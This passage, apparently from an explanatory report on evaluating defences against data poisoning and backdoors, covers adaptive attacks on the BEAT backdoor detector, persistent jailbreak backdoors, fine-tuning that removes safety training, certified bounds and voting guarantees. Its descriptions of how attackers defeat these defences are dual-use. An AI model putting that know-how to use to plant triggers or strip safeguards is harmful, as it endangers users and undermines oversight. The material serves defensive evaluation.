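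Tramèr and colleagues found other warning signs. One paper ran its attack for at most 40 steps, while the re-examination started with 400. Another combined four goals in a single formula without balancing them, so the attack probably optimised one and made little progress on the rest. In the same paper, two versions of a standard attack that usually perform within a few points of each other succeeded 8.5% and 32% of the time. The cause was a non-standard implementation. A large unexplained gap between similar attacks is a good reason to read the code before trusting the defence.

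It is hard to tell how often researchers test backdoor defences against adaptive attacks. About 58% of the papers in the survey by Abad and colleagues reportedly consider an adaptive attacker, yet the survey's introduction describes defences as "almost never tested against adaptive attackers". Both could be true if many papers discuss such an attacker without building a serious attack, but readers have to guess. The survey also describes its own experiments as including adaptive attacks, although the five it lists are all published attacks such as BadNets and Blended. Under the stricter definition, an adaptive attack must target the particular defence under test.

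### Adaptive tests on language models

The clearest recent example is BEAT, a detector that checks prompts while a model is in use. Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025) designed it in *Probe before You Talk* to detect backdoors that make a chat model comply with harmful requests. The defender keeps a harmful request, called the probe, that the model reliably refuses. When a user sends a prompt, BEAT adds it to the probe, samples several replies, and compares their opening words with the model's usual replies to the probe alone. An ordinary prompt hardly changes the refusals, but one containing the backdoor's trigger tends to make the model comply, so a large change in the opening words suggests that the trigger is present.

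Yi and colleagues tested BEAT on eight existing attacks and three models, including GPT-3.5-turbo. It told triggered prompts from untriggered ones with an average AUROC above 99.6%. BEAT relies on the assumption that a trigger which unlocks other harmful requests will also unlock its probe. When the attacker knew the probe, that assumption failed and the AUROC fell to 42%, which is worse than guessing.

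They reply that the defender can keep the probe secret and change it. This is a fair answer, since a probe is much more like a cryptographic key than a filter's design is. But BEAT's security then depends on how well an attacker could guess the probe. The most informative test would use an attacker who knows how the defender chooses probes, and perhaps the list of candidates, but not the final choice. The developer needs the result of that test, which would probably fall between 42% and 99.6%.

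Attackers can also use a defender's tools while preparing the poison. Draganov and colleagues, for example, screened their data with the model that later served as a reviewer. In *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) report a backdoor that withstood all seven defences they tried, whereas five older attacks had limited success or failed against the defences. However, their attacker trains the model and so has more control than a data poisoner.

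An attacker doesn't always need detailed knowledge of a defence to defeat it. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) studies people who download an open model and fine-tune it to remove its safety training. Here the defender commits first, unlike in data poisoning, and the attacker has the weights. Developers had designed most earlier defences against low-compute methods such as LoRA, and the paper tested them against full fine-tuning. It also introduces a defence, PATCHER, which repeatedly simulates a long attack during safety training and teaches the model to stay safe afterwards. The table shows how often a 1.5-billion-parameter model complied with one set of harmful requests after an attacker had fine-tuned it on each of three datasets.

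| Defence | BeaverTails | PKU-SafeRLHF | Toxic-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary supervised fine-tuning | 56.0% | 70.4% | 76.1% |
| Vaccine | 72.6% | 78.5% | 84.5% |
| Booster | 57.4% | 68.2% | 77.7% |
| TAR | 91.2% | 92.1% | 97.0% |
| PATCHER | 18.2% | 37.1% | 71.4% |

The three older defences did no better than ordinary fine-tuning, apart from a two-point gain for Booster that is well within the variation between runs. PATCHER did far better on the first dataset, where it achieved the paper's headline 67.5% reduction, but on Toxic-DPO the reduction was only 6%. An attacker can choose the dataset, so the last column is the best guide to PATCHER's protection on these requests. Similarly, when a paper on poisoning averages over several attacks, the evaluator should look for the most successful one, because an attacker who has read the paper will start with it.

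### Guarantees instead of tests

An adaptive test can show that a defence fails, but it can't rule out a better attack. A certified guarantee is a mathematical proof that no attack within a stated budget can do more than a stated amount of harm. It holds even if the attacker knows everything about the defence, and it doesn't depend on anyone's skill at devising attacks.

*Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* calculates such a limit for a particular dataset and filter. According to Koh and colleagues, its method could protect simple classifiers on two image datasets but couldn't guarantee the safety of classifiers trained on Enron or IMDB. Their attacks later did the most damage on Enron and IMDB, so the calculation had correctly identified the vulnerable cases.

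The paper's guaranteed 4% limit on error applied only to a filter that the attacker couldn't influence. When the attacker could also shift the class averages that the filter relied on, the same 30% of poison raised the error on handwritten digits by 39 percentage points. The calculation also relies on a convex loss, which linear classifiers have but neural networks lack.

A limit on average error also gives little protection against backdoors. If one prompt in 10,000 contains the trigger, misbehaving on every such prompt raises a model's average error by only 0.01 percentage points.

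Voting can give a guarantee that does cover triggers. The developer splits the training data into separate parts, trains a model on each, and uses the answer that most of the models give. Each poisoned example can affect only the model trained on its part, as long as adding an example never moves the others between parts. If there are k models and a share s of them would give the right answer without poison, B poisoned examples can change at most B votes. On a yes-or-no question, the right answer is certain to win if

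s × k − B > (1 − s) × k + B.

For Brindlecote, B is 250. Even if all the models would agree without poison, the developer needs at least 501 of them, each trained on about 200 of the 100,000 examples. If only 80% would agree, she needs 834, with about 120 examples each. Ten times as much poison would require ten times as many models, each trained on a tenth as many examples.

This might be practical for a small classifier, but not for a large chat model, because each of the 834 copies would need its own fine-tuning run and would have to answer every question. Each copy would also learn less from its 120 examples than a single model would from all 100,000. The copies would all start from the same pretrained model, so the guarantee wouldn't cover poison in the pretraining data. Voting is also harder when models write free text. The copies can vote on whether a message is spam, but if asked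 about a kettle, they would probably all write different answers, with no majority to choose.
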